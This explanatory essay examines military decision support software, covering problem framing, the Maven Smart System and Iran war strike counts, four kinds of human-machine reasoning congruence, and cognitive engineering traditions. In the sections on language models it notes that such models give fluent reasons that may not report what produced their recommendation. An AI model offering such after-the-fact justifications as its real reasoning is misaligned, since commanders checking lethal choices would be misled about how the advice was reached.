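# Human-like and opaque machine reasoning in military decision support

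## Military decision support and the way commanders frame problems

A military decision support system is software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe the early ones as intricate decision trees (long chains of if-then questions) to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. Current systems also pick out vehicles in drone video, sift intercepted messages and draft plans. Commanders want these systems because they still have to make decisions with incomplete, confusing and constantly changing information, and there is more of it than a staff can read.

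### What the software does at each stage

Accounts of military decision-making usually use the American colonel John Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act. Decision support covers the first three steps.

Military decision support starts with collecting data. Satellites, drones, radars and phone intercepts produce far more of it than analysts can look through, so software goes through it first. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the American data company Palantir. Its vision models detect and track vehicles and buildings in images, and its language-processing models search text for hostile actors, their whereabouts and their intentions.

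In the next step, assessment, the software combines these detections into one picture of where each side's forces are. The staff (or, increasingly, the software) then works out what the enemy can do and will probably do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) stress the importance of this step in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. If the forecast of the enemy's plan is wrong, the staff will plan for a threat that does not arise.

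The system may then propose a list of targets, each with a suitable weapon, or a course of action, which is a candidate plan that a staff compares with others before a commander chooses. In the planning process that Park and colleagues set out, the staff first analyses the mission's objectives, constraints and resources, then develops several courses of action, then tests them in wargames and simulations. A system that ranks the results is recommending the course of action it places first.

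The later stages of decision support have a weaker basis than the earlier ones. Someone can look again to check whether a detected tank is there, but a course of action's "probability of success" is a forecast about people who are trying to make the plan fail. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out that even weather, which follows well-understood physics, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead. They also cite research showing that developers have adequately validated few of the tactical and operational models that are not based on physics, though commanders still receive these models.

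A decision support system only gives advice, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Probasco and colleagues draw the line at physical control. They exclude software that guides a missile in its final seconds or steers a swarm of drones, because nobody uses its output to make a decision. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Probasco and colleagues note that some early demonstrations of language-model products went from analysing intelligence to sending commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. And an officer with a few seconds to approve each target does formally make a decision, though it may involve little judgment.

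### Three ways to build one

The oldest method is to write the rules by hand. A programmer working with an artillery officer might write a rule that marks a vehicle as a priority if it has tracks and a long barrel and is within thirty kilometres of the front. When the system flags a vehicle, anyone can print out the rules that applied and dispute them. Park and colleagues credit rule-based systems with high interpretability and reliability for this reason. However, somebody has to foresee every case. A rulebook with ten thousand entries is also hard to read, although the reasons are still written out in words.

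The second method is to train a model on data. Developers show it many thousands of images with labels such as "tank" or "lorry", and a mathematical procedure gradually adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes rules for recognising a tank. Engineers can inspect every number and repeat every calculation, but typically no single number stands for "barrel" or "tracks", so even a full record of the calculation does not give an officer a reason to assess. This matters most when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that spots flooded buildings from the air. If it was trained on images from Houston, it might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. If the model used hand-written rules instead, a reader might notice a rule that only applied in Texas.

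Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the third way. They are trained models too, so the same difficulty applies, on a much larger scale. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. Language models are also harder to test. Testers can measure how often a tank detector fails at its one job, but a language model will take on nearly any request, and small changes in wording can change the reply. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will stretch such tools to tasks that nobody has tested. A language model can also supply reasons on demand, in fluent prose, but those reasons are further output from the same process and may not report what actually produced the recommendation. A reader can therefore believe they have traced the answer when they have only read a plausible story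 about it. When people cannot trace how a system got from its inputs to its output, researchers call the system opaque, and there are several kinds of opacity.

Real products mix these methods. According to Palantir, MetaConstellation uses trained models to detect objects, rules written by users to trigger alerts, and a language interface to answer questions in plain English. An analyst could therefore see which rule triggered an alert without knowing why the model classified the object as a missile launcher.

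### Problem framing

All of these systems work on a problem that somebody has already framed. Framing a problem means deciding what the goal is, which features of the situation matter, which options exist and which limits apply.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) describes solving a problem as searching a problem space. The space consists of states (the ways things could stand), a goal, and a set of permitted moves that turn one state into another. A solution is a series of moves that leads from the present state to the goal. In chess, the states are positions on the board, the permitted moves are the legal ones, and the goal is checkmate. The rules of chess fix all of this in advance, but in war the staff has to construct the space before anyone can search it. Anything they leave out of the description of the states cannot affect the answer.

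An invented example shows how much depends on this. A staff has eight guided missiles for the night. The enemy has twelve rocket launchers, each loaded with one rocket, and each fires one rocket a day at a port. It takes one missile to destroy a launcher and six to destroy the single well-stocked depot from which all twelve reload.

If the goal is to destroy as many targets as possible tonight, the only thing worth tracking is which targets are still standing, and the obvious choice is to hit eight launchers. Hitting the depot would use six missiles and leave enough for only two launchers, for a total of three targets.

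If the goal is instead that as few rockets as possible hit the port over the next seven days, the description of each state also has to include ammunition. If the staff destroys eight launchers, the remaining four can fire every day for a week, which makes 28 rockets. If it destroys the depot and two launchers, ten launchers remain, but each has only the rocket already loaded, which makes 10. The second plan is now much better, even though it destroys three targets rather than eight. A limit reduces the permitted moves. For example, if the depot stands beside a hospital and the commander has ruled out striking it, destroying eight launchers is again the best plan.

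The arithmetic is correct throughout. A program built for the first goal will return "eight launchers" every time, and a commander who has the second goal in mind may approve it without noticing that it answers a different question. The commander can find this mismatch in framing if the program displays its goal and the facts it took into account, but has to guess at both if the program is opaque and displays only a ranked list.

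### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon is consolidating much of its command-and-control software around one platform, the Maven Smart System. The platform grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017, and Palantir is its main software integrator. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists its inputs as satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data, and objects that vision software has detected in drone video. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results in a single interface. By September 2026 the department was also using the system for force readiness and budgeting data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

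The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 that September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They work in the Joint Staff, the regional and functional commands, the individual services and the National Guard Bureau. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has been giving accounts to authorised personnel at every level, and the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system (Harper, November 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

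Maven also contains language models, which have changed during the year. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan describes Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer in the Iran war. The Pentagon then moved its classified work away from Anthropic after the two disagreed over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael was telling reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. His comments do not establish whether the models set up a targeting problem in the same way, and a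 user could not tell from the interface.

Accounts differ on how much of the reasoning Maven does. Brennan describes it as identifying and prioritising targets. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, is more reserved about military AI in general. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him telling a conference in November that automated target recognition has "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". The two accounts are compatible if "prioritising" means sorting a list by criteria that people have chosen, but they conflict if it means judging what a target is worth.

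### Scale in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US military named Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek that November, gives the commonly cited figures of more than 1,000 targets struck within 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 after one month.

The first figure is correct as an American total. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it at a briefing on 2 March and counted Israel's strikes separately, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The second figure is correct but dated about a week too early. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, counted more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, according to its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for that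 date. Its one-month report, released on 1 April, put the total above 12,300, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). CENTCOM's count did not pass 13,000 until the fact sheet for 6 April, the 38th day. That is still an average of more than 340 targets a day.

Maven's share of this is much less certain. Stanley says it "helped" strike the 13,000, and the Washington Post gave AI part of the credit for the first day, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). But Caine said the opening strikes came from months, in some cases years, of planning against that particular set of targets. None of these counts separates the targets Maven proposed from those human planners had already listed. The evidence for speed is more direct, though it too comes from the military. Brennan cites Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, who said AI had cut some processes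 from hours or days to seconds, and an Air Force general who said threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

The war also provided a larger example of the problem with the launchers and the depot. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems are not used to assess whether more and faster strikes will bring victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused such strikes with winning. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, which is close to success if the goal is to work through a list. Yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper had framed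 the goal differently again, as degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders, and declared it met in under forty days.

Feldstein, an outsider, does not blame the software for the problem. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and people had chosen what to count.

One remedy would be to build systems that set up a problem as the commander does, with the same goal, relevant facts and limits. The commander could then recognise the answer and see where it went wrong. But a machine that shares the commander's frame also shares its gaps, so if the staff overlooked a depot, the software would leave it out too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which merely copies current practice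 can speed up that kind of error. The warning has some force in a war whose first day included a strike on a girls' school in Minab. A system with its own frame might catch such an assumption, or it might drop a limit that the commander took for granted and never stated. If its reasoning is opaque, the commander may be unable to tell which has happened.

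## Four ways a machine can reason like a person

Software can share a commander's framing of a problem and still reach its answer by steps no commander would take. It can also give the commander's answer for reasons that would never occur to a commander. Congruence is the general term for the degree to which a machine's problem-solving matches a person's, and it comes in four kinds:

- Congruence of representation: the machine describes the problem in the person's categories.
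- Congruence of process: it goes through similar steps.
- Congruence of solution: it reaches the answer the person would have reached.
- Congruence of values: it weighs good and bad outcomes as the person would.

This division is new here and is not standard terminology. Researchers have mostly studied the four kinds separately, under other names.

### Choosing where to cross a river

Suppose software recommends where a brigade should cross a defended river. At least 400 Russian soldiers died in one such attempt, a failed attack across the Siversky Donets in eastern Ukraine in May 2022, according to Military Times' *US troops practice water crossings after Russia's bloody failures* (2023).

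Staffs already have terms for weighing where to cross. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90.12/MCWP 3-17.1* (2008), a manual on crossing gaps, lists factors including the current, the width and depth of the water, the banks, the roads on both sides and any high ground from which the enemy could fire on the crossing. The manual favours places where the enemy bank bulges towards the attacker, because troops along a wide stretch of the near bank can then fire on a small area of the far one. Speed also matters because both sides are racing to build up forces on the far bank.

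In this invented case, the staff has shortlisted two sites. At the Bend, the enemy bank bulges the right way, but the road on the far side is poor. The Mill has good roads, but an enemy-held ridge overlooks it. The staff has ruled out a third site, the Marsh, because the ground looks too soft for vehicles. The commander starts with the Bend because it is most like sites that have worked before, imagines the crossing there from beginning to end, and chooses it when nothing goes badly wrong.

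The commander would also accept up to five extra casualties to get the brigade across an hour sooner. That rate turns time and losses into a single score, five times the hours plus the casualties, where lower is better. The last column shows the scores if an hour is worth ten casualties instead.

| Site | Hours to cross | Expected casualties | Score at 5 per hour | Score at 10 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
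| Bend | 14 | 40 | 110 | 180 |
| Mill | 8 | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Marsh | 10 | 45 | 95 | 145 |

A program with congruence of representation alone might describe both shortlisted sites in the manual's categories, so that the commander can read every entry. But it evaluates the two sites together, using a formula in which its developers have set an hour equal to ten casualties, and it recommends the Mill. Researchers who compare representations call their subject representational alignment, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) offers a common framework for comparing any two systems, such as a monkey and a human. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) notes that one of the field's central questions is whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour, which they do not in this example.

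Matching labels can also mislead. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example of a model that reasons soundly using concepts that mean the opposite of the human concepts they seem to match. A crossing program could contain a quantity labelled "firm bank" that rises as the ground gets softer, and still give good answers because its later calculations allow for this. An officer who changed that quantity by hand to match its label would make the answer worse.

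Imagine a program that is congruent with the commander in process alone. Much as the commander does, it takes one site at a time, simulates the crossing from the first boat to the last vehicle, and stops at the first site that passes. But it describes the sites in thousands of unnamed quantities learned from satellite images, and its only test is whether the brigade gets across within ten hours. The Bend fails this test and the Mill passes. Designers of early expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from specialists) called copying an expert's thinking cognitive emulation. According to Slatter's *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, most of the better-known systems made little or no explicit attempt at it, even though they relied on experts' knowledge.

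A program that has only congruence of solution recommends the Bend because crossing there takes the fewest bridge sections. It ignores time and casualties, so its agreement with a person is a coincidence. On the next river, the narrowest stretch may lie under enemy guns. Experimenters call this kind of match strategic conformance.

Finally, a program could share only the commander's values. It treats an hour as equal to five casualties, but it simulates millions of crossings along the whole river, including stretches the staff dismissed. It predicts that the ground at the Marsh will bear vehicles after all and recommends crossing there. If its forecasts are right, this plan is the best by the commander's own standard, even though the commander would not have chosen it.

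Medical triage provides examples of matching values. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents scenarios that often have no right answer, with choices labelled by attributes such as risk aversion. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a model has to decide whether to treat a thief or the less seriously injured person who tried to stop the thief. It normally treats the thief first, but it treats the other person first when the prompt tells it to give weight to moral desert. The underlying technology can vary. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, compares how well two very different kinds of program match a decision-maker. A program that matches a person's values can also copy their faults. For example, the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide which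 of the wounded is treated first, so a program matched to a medic who favoured the deserving would repeat the medic's mistake.

### Transparency, predictability, accuracy and fluent prose

People easily confuse congruence with transparency. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. It looked up its moves in a table that gave the best move for each of about four million positions. In *The Creative Computer*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie (1984) describes what happened when two International Masters played the queen's side against it. Every position they faced was winning, but they could not win. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which players learn never to do. The masters wanted to know the strategy behind this, but Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table.

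Nothing in the table was hidden. Van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that someone could print it like a telephone directory, and anyone could look up the right move without understanding it. Conversely, if a program contains only the rules of chess and searches through every continuation, people can easily check that its instructions are correct, but nobody could carry them out in their head. Michie called the overlap, where a person can both understand a method and carry it out, the "human window".

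A river-crossing table could list a recommended site for every combination of current, width, bank and enemy position. Its representation would match the staff's only in the column headings, because no row would contain the idea that the ridge is a threat or that the build-up is a race. Whether such a table counts as transparent depends on what the speaker means by the word. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, debates about military AI use it for explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. One remedy for opaque rules is to break the problem into parts that an expert would recognise before a program derives any rules. Shapiro did this for chess endings in a thesis and got rules that people could understand, whereas earlier methods had often produced opaque ones.

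Predictability is a separate property. A program might approve any site where the river's width in metres plus ten times the number of buildings within a kilometre is less than 200, because its developers found that this rule fitted the records of past exercises. An officer with a map could always work out the program's answer, but no planner thinks this way, and nobody could explain why 199 is acceptable and 201 is not.

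Staffs use simple triggers themselves, so simplicity is not the problem. In the U.S. Army's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings*, for example, Major Bruce Leuthold, an engineer planner, describes holding back the rafts until the assault force has stopped direct enemy fire from the far side. Any officer can see why and tell when an exception might be safe. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI. Some people argue that predictability is enough.

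Congruence is also distinct from accuracy. The program that recommends the Marsh may be right where the commander is wrong, and a program that shares all the commander's assumptions may miss the same minefield. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) separately measures how often participants and a model chose the same label and how accurate they were as a team. Agreement rose in every group when participants could correct the model's intermediate concepts, but that alone would not show that the shared answers were right.

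A language model is the hardest case because it can write like a staff officer. Asked about the river, it may reply that the Bend offers a favourable salient, covered approaches and acceptable risk. Those considerations may not have produced its choice, so it may have any of the four kinds of congruence, or none. An article by Thom Hawkins and two colleagues for the Modern War Institute describes an officer at an Army workshop who worried about presenting an AI-generated course of action to his commander without being able to say why the system recommended it. A language model would give him an explanation to present, whether or not it was the real reason for the recommendation.

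### The trouble with "recognition"

Describing the machine in human terms also causes problems. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in 2021 that he could not imagine automated target recognition doing worse than human memory. He compared the task to a gunner's flash-card test, on which he said a system could surely score above 90 per cent. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, object that the gunner and the software do different jobs. A person who recognises a target also works out why part of a scene might be a legitimate target, has a rough sense of how sure to be, and can cope with unfamiliar scenes. The software applies patterns and returns an answer even when none of them fits. They argue that calling this "recognition" overstates what the software does.

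The flash cards measure congruence of solution, or how often the software gives the label that a competent person would give. The word "recognition" also suggests congruence of representation and process, which the score does not measure. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that is 98 per cent accurate where a trained person is 88 per cent accurate. They ask whether an operator under fire would question it, and whether a better average means a better answer in that operator's situation.

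Carchidi (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Made in Humanity's Image*, takes up the point and adds that people can recognise a target by reasoning about things that are not in the image. He finds the same habit in China, where some officials took AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go as a sign that AI could handle wartime strategy. Both articles describe the systems of their day. Newer models can discuss a scene as well as label it, so a flat denial that software reasons about targets is now harder to defend. The warning about the word still applies, because it is even easier to assume that a model sees a target as a gunner does when the model can talk about it.

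### The argument for matching

The case for congruence in military advice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People check best what they can follow.
2. They follow best what matches their own framing of the problem.
3. Choices that may kill people need checking.
4. So a machine that advises on such choices should match the person who checks it.

Michie made an early version of this argument, partly in response to three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack in 1979 and 1980. If an air-defence system reports twenty Russian missiles, he wrote, the officer in charge must be able to ask, "What makes you think that?" He wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable". The argument's first two premises are claims about how people behave, which experiments can test, while the third is a moral and legal demand.

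The first premise mainly favours congruence of process, because following a recommendation means going through its steps and finding the one that fails. Van Emden and Vellino describe a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s whose operators could not understand what the controlling computer was doing. The operators were tempted to intervene when it was working well, learned to stand back, and then failed to intervene when they needed to. But people can also check an answer without following the reasoning, as engineers could by testing the soil at the Marsh. The premise therefore matters most when nobody can test the answer before acting on it.

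Congruence of representation would serve the second premise. Jones, in *Graphical interfaces for knowledge engineering*, reports a similar view, that a system's procedures and knowledge should appear consistent with the user's own. Since they only have to appear consistent, a program could work in its own way and translate for the user, which Slatter says some designers preferred. Michie thought that a friendly front end was not enough for a complex subject. He compared it to giving telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth is in the way. Designers also have to decide whose framing to match. Slatter notes that experts in the same field reason differently and that nobody can meaningfully average their thinking. Matching is probably harder still in a brigade, where engineers and gunners work in different fields.

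The third premise is the most relevant to values, because checking a lethal choice includes checking how many casualties the program would accept to save an hour. But the premise does not strictly require the program's values to match the commander's. The commander needs to see the rate at which the program trades casualties for time, and may examine an unfamiliar rate more carefully than a familiar one.

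None of the premises supports congruence of solution. A program that had to give the commander's answer could never suggest the Marsh, and its agreement would give the commander less reason to check that answer. If this kind of match helps, it probably does so by making people more willing to accept advice.

Michie also stated the main objection to his view, which is that machines and brains have different strengths, so programmers should not copy human defects. He accepted that matching human reasoning would reduce performance somewhat, but thought the loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. For simpler tasks, he was happy to use programs that people could not follow. His answer works less well in war, where the lost performance may be time or lives. Limiting the program to sites the staff would consider means crossing at the Bend instead of the Marsh, which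 takes four more hours and avoids five casualties. The commander values four hours as much as avoiding twenty casualties, so the Bend is the worse choice unless the forecast for the Marsh is wrong and the staff could have found the mistake only in a program it could follow.

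## Three traditions in cognitive engineering

Designers who want a machine to reason like a person have to decide what it should match. Cognitive engineering, which designs equipment around the thinking a job requires, has three traditions that answer this differently. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty, would match the machine to the expert's mind. Followers of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen would match it to the structure of the work. A third group, which includes the American researcher David Woods, thinks neither is enough because designers should design the joint cognitive system, which is a person and a machine analysed as one unit that thinks and acts.

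Rasmussen, Woods and the psychologist Gary Klein knew one another. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) lists all three among the participants in a 1989 workshop in Dayton, Ohio. Hoffman (2015), in *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges*, counts the workshop as the first conference on naturalistic decision making. All three wanted to study people at work, but they had different ideas about what a machine should do for those people.

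### Matching the expert's mind

Earlier research on decisions had mostly measured people against mathematical ideals and found that they fell short. Klein instead wanted to know "how people perform well under difficult conditions", as Hoffman quotes him. In the 1980s he and his colleagues asked fire crew commanders how they had handled their hardest urban fires. The textbook method is to list the options, score each one against several criteria and pick the highest score. The researchers expected that commanders under pressure would compare only two options, but the commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options.

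Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, sets out the model that came from these interviews. A recognition-primed decision is a choice made by recognising a familiar type of situation and mentally testing the first workable action:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type. This brings four things to mind: which goals are sensible, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what people usually do.
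2. If something unexpected happens, the commander takes it as a sign of having misread the situation and looks again.
3. If the stakes are high or the action is complicated, the commander imagines carrying it out here, from start to finish. Klein calls this mental simulation.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and if that fails, moves on to the next action and tests that one on its own.

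The search stops at the first action that works, which may not be the best one. The commander who chose the Bend for the river crossing decided this way and never compared it with the Mill.

The hard part is often working out what is going on. To do this, the decision-maker may check the evidence against the features of known situations, look for a similar past case, or build a story that would explain the events. Klein's main example of story building comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988. An American cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer with each orbit. They switched on their search radars. Then the lead aircraft locked onto one of the ships with its fire-control radar, which a pilot uses before firing a missile. The cruiser's captain would have been justified in shooting.

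Instead, he tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but he could not find a plausible story in which they did. Attackers would not fly in plain view or leave their radars on while flying away from the ships, especially when Iran was having trouble maintaining those radars and used them as little as possible. But everything the pilots did made sense if they were only harassing him. He acted on that explanation but prepared for an attack in case it was wrong. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings, told his crew what a missile launch would look like, and set the range at which he would fire. The crew also imagined what would happen if they took various precautions. They rejected chaff, which decoys missiles, because it might have diverted one into the flagship. The fighters eventually left.

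A decision analyst would have drawn a tree with two actions (fire or hold) and two hypotheses (attack or harassment), then asked the captain for probabilities and a value for each of the four outcomes. Klein considers such a tree irrelevant, because the captain was trying to work out what the pilots intended. Once he had done that, the choice of action was fairly obvious. A machine that matched his thinking would therefore help him build and test a story about the pilots' intentions, perhaps by showing how the fighters' range had changed and which facts did not fit. The US Navy's TADMUS project later built an aid along these lines. Klein reports that earlier aids based on formal decision theory had usually disappointed, because users did not think in the way the mathematics required and avoided using the aids.

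Klein adds that programmers could easily simulate the model's steps but that this would accomplish little, because the model's power comes from the experience behind the recognition. Making a machine's process congruent with an expert's is therefore easier than giving it the expert's knowledge of which situations are alike.

Klein thinks comparing options works better than recognition when there is time, the data are good, the goals are clear, and people need to justify the choice to others. He thinks it would probably be a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site by recognition, and equally a mistake for a pilot to compare options feature by feature when an engine fails during take-off. An officer with seconds to approve a target is closer to the pilot, while a staff with weeks to plan a campaign has time to compare several courses of action.

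### When experience deserves trust

The main objection to this tradition is that experience does not always teach people the right lessons. Daniel Kahneman, whose research on biases made him a natural critic of Klein's approach, examined this problem with Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting does not. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of a judgement when the conditions are missing.

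Only some military tasks meet these conditions. A gunner who corrects fire sees where each shell lands. A commander who judges an enemy general's intentions may do so only a few times in a career, may never learn the truth, and faces an opponent who gains by defying expectations. Even the captain in the Gulf got poor feedback. The fighters left, but they would have done so whether they were harassing him or had planned an attack and lost their nerve. Klein says that nobody can call the decision to hold fire right or wrong. The incident therefore illustrates how story building works but is not evidence that it is reliable.

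Klein partly agrees, since he co-wrote the conditions and had always presented his model as an account of experienced people. His 1993 report describes a review of about 450 decision points recounted by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses. They admitted to 25 wrong choices, and the reviewers traced 21 of these to lack of experience. One new fire commander, for example, did not notice that a building had a type of frame that a small fire can make unstable. On this evidence, such people need more experience, not a different way of thinking. But the review counted only errors that people admitted. Someone who never gets clear feedback may not know that they made an error, so the review provides little evidence about the settings that the objection concerns.

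A better reply is that the model relies on more than a first impression. The captain tested his story against the facts and prepared for it to be wrong. The alternatives also have trouble in such settings. Klein notes that formal comparison needs clear goals, good data and agreed weights, which a commander without reliable feedback will often lack too. Kahneman and Klein accepted that a statistical rule can beat experts where cues are weak but real, because the rule applies them consistently. But someone has to derive the rule from similar past cases, and armies have many more of those for vehicle breakdowns than for enemy intentions.

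### Matching the structure of the work

Rasmussen worked on displays to reduce accidents in nuclear power plants. In a new kind of accident, operators have no pattern to recognise, but the physics of the plant still applies. He therefore wanted to design around the facts of the work, which hold whatever the operators believe.

He distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987), in *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics*, illustrate them with combat pilots:

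- Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic. A pilot who dodges a missile flies a practised manoeuvre and keeps adjusting it to the missile's distance and angle.
- Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as the height and distance that will keep an aircraft hidden from a particular radar. The pilot does not need to reason about why the rule works.
- Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. A pilot who meets an unexpected group of missile sites has to use knowledge of what they can do to imagine how different routes would turn out.

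With practice, a task moves from knowledge to rules and from rules to skill, and a surprise can move it back. A machine that matches a pilot's reasoning on a routine flight may therefore not match it when something goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues also think the rule level involves more than separate rules. Pilots seem to rely on whole scripts, such as the usual sequence of a strike mission, to know what to expect and which rules matter at each stage.

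To describe the work itself, Rasmussen used an abstraction hierarchy, which sets out the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The river crossing might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | River crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Get the brigade across, fit to fight |
| Abstract function | The quantities and priorities that people have to balance | Build-up on the far bank compared with the enemy's; time against casualties |
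| Generalised function | The jobs that need doing | Suppress enemy fire, move vehicles across, control traffic |
| Physical function | The equipment and what it can do | Rafts, bridge sections, guns |
| Physical form | Where things are and what state they are in | Position of each raft, slope of the bank |

Moving up the table shows why something matters, and moving down shows how to achieve it. Suppose two rafts sink. An officer can go up from the rafts to their job of moving vehicles across, then back down to other equipment that could do it, such as the bridge sections. Going up one more level shows whether the delay matters, which depends on how fast the enemy is building up. The officer can do all this without having lost rafts before.

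Rasmussen and Kim Vicente turned the hierarchy into a method for designing displays, called ecological interface design. It aims to make the limits and relationships in the work visible, so that people do not have to calculate or remember them. The method has one principle for each level of behaviour. For skills, people should be able to act directly on what they see. For rules, each constraint in the work should have its own consistent visual cue. For knowledge-based reasoning, the display should show the whole hierarchy, so that people can think through unforeseen problems. A display for a river crossing might draw each side's build-up on the far bank as a line, so that the commander could see at once where the enemy's line would overtake the brigade's.

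Bennett, Posey and Shattuck applied the method to army command in *Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (2008). Their prototype, RAPTOR, gives a battalion commander a graphic of the force ratio (friendly strength compared with the enemy's) and shows the remaining resources, such as tanks, ammunition and fuel. A display of this kind presents the state of the battle, and the commander reasons about it in whatever way suits the moment. It does not have to imitate an expert or recommend anything.

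The method suits a power plant better than a battle, because the enemy's intentions do not follow from physical laws. A display for the captain in the Gulf could have shown when the fighters would come within missile range, but not whether their pilots meant to fire. The force ratio is partly a judgement, since somebody has to decide how many infantry are worth one tank. Analysts also choose the purposes at the top of the hierarchy, so the display can leave out whatever they overlook.

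### Treating the pair as the unit

A machine could match an expert's mind or the structure of the work and still work poorly with its user. Woods makes this case in *Cognitive Technologies* by imagining a computer consultant of the kind developers were building in the mid-1980s. The user starts a session, enters the data the program prompts for, and receives a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, then accepts or overrides the answer. The designers have concentrated on making the answers usually correct, and have left the user to enter data and catch the bad answers.

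Woods thinks this arrangement puts the person in a double bind. The person is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine produces. If wrongly overriding the machine would have serious enough consequences, the person may never override it. Alternatively, the person may find reasons to reject everything it recommends. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind because they hand over both authority and responsibility.

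Catching bad answers also takes expertise, and people may lose it if the machine does the work that used to keep them in practice. The related tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself is called automation bias. Woods quotes a description of engineers who let a program lay out an integrated circuit. The program tells them to keep out, then stops with five wires unconnected. The engineers have to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, so they have to rethink the whole problem from the beginning. A staff officer who receives a nearly workable plan from an opaque program would be in much the same position.

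Woods draws a better model from studies of people who advised computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concludes that a good adviser can answer questions such as what would happen if the user did something, what side effects it would have and what has to be in place first. At the river, a program that advised this way might recommend the Mill but also warn a commander who preferred the Bend that the poor road beyond it would hold up the build-up, or answer a question about what would happen if the guns failed to silence the ridge.

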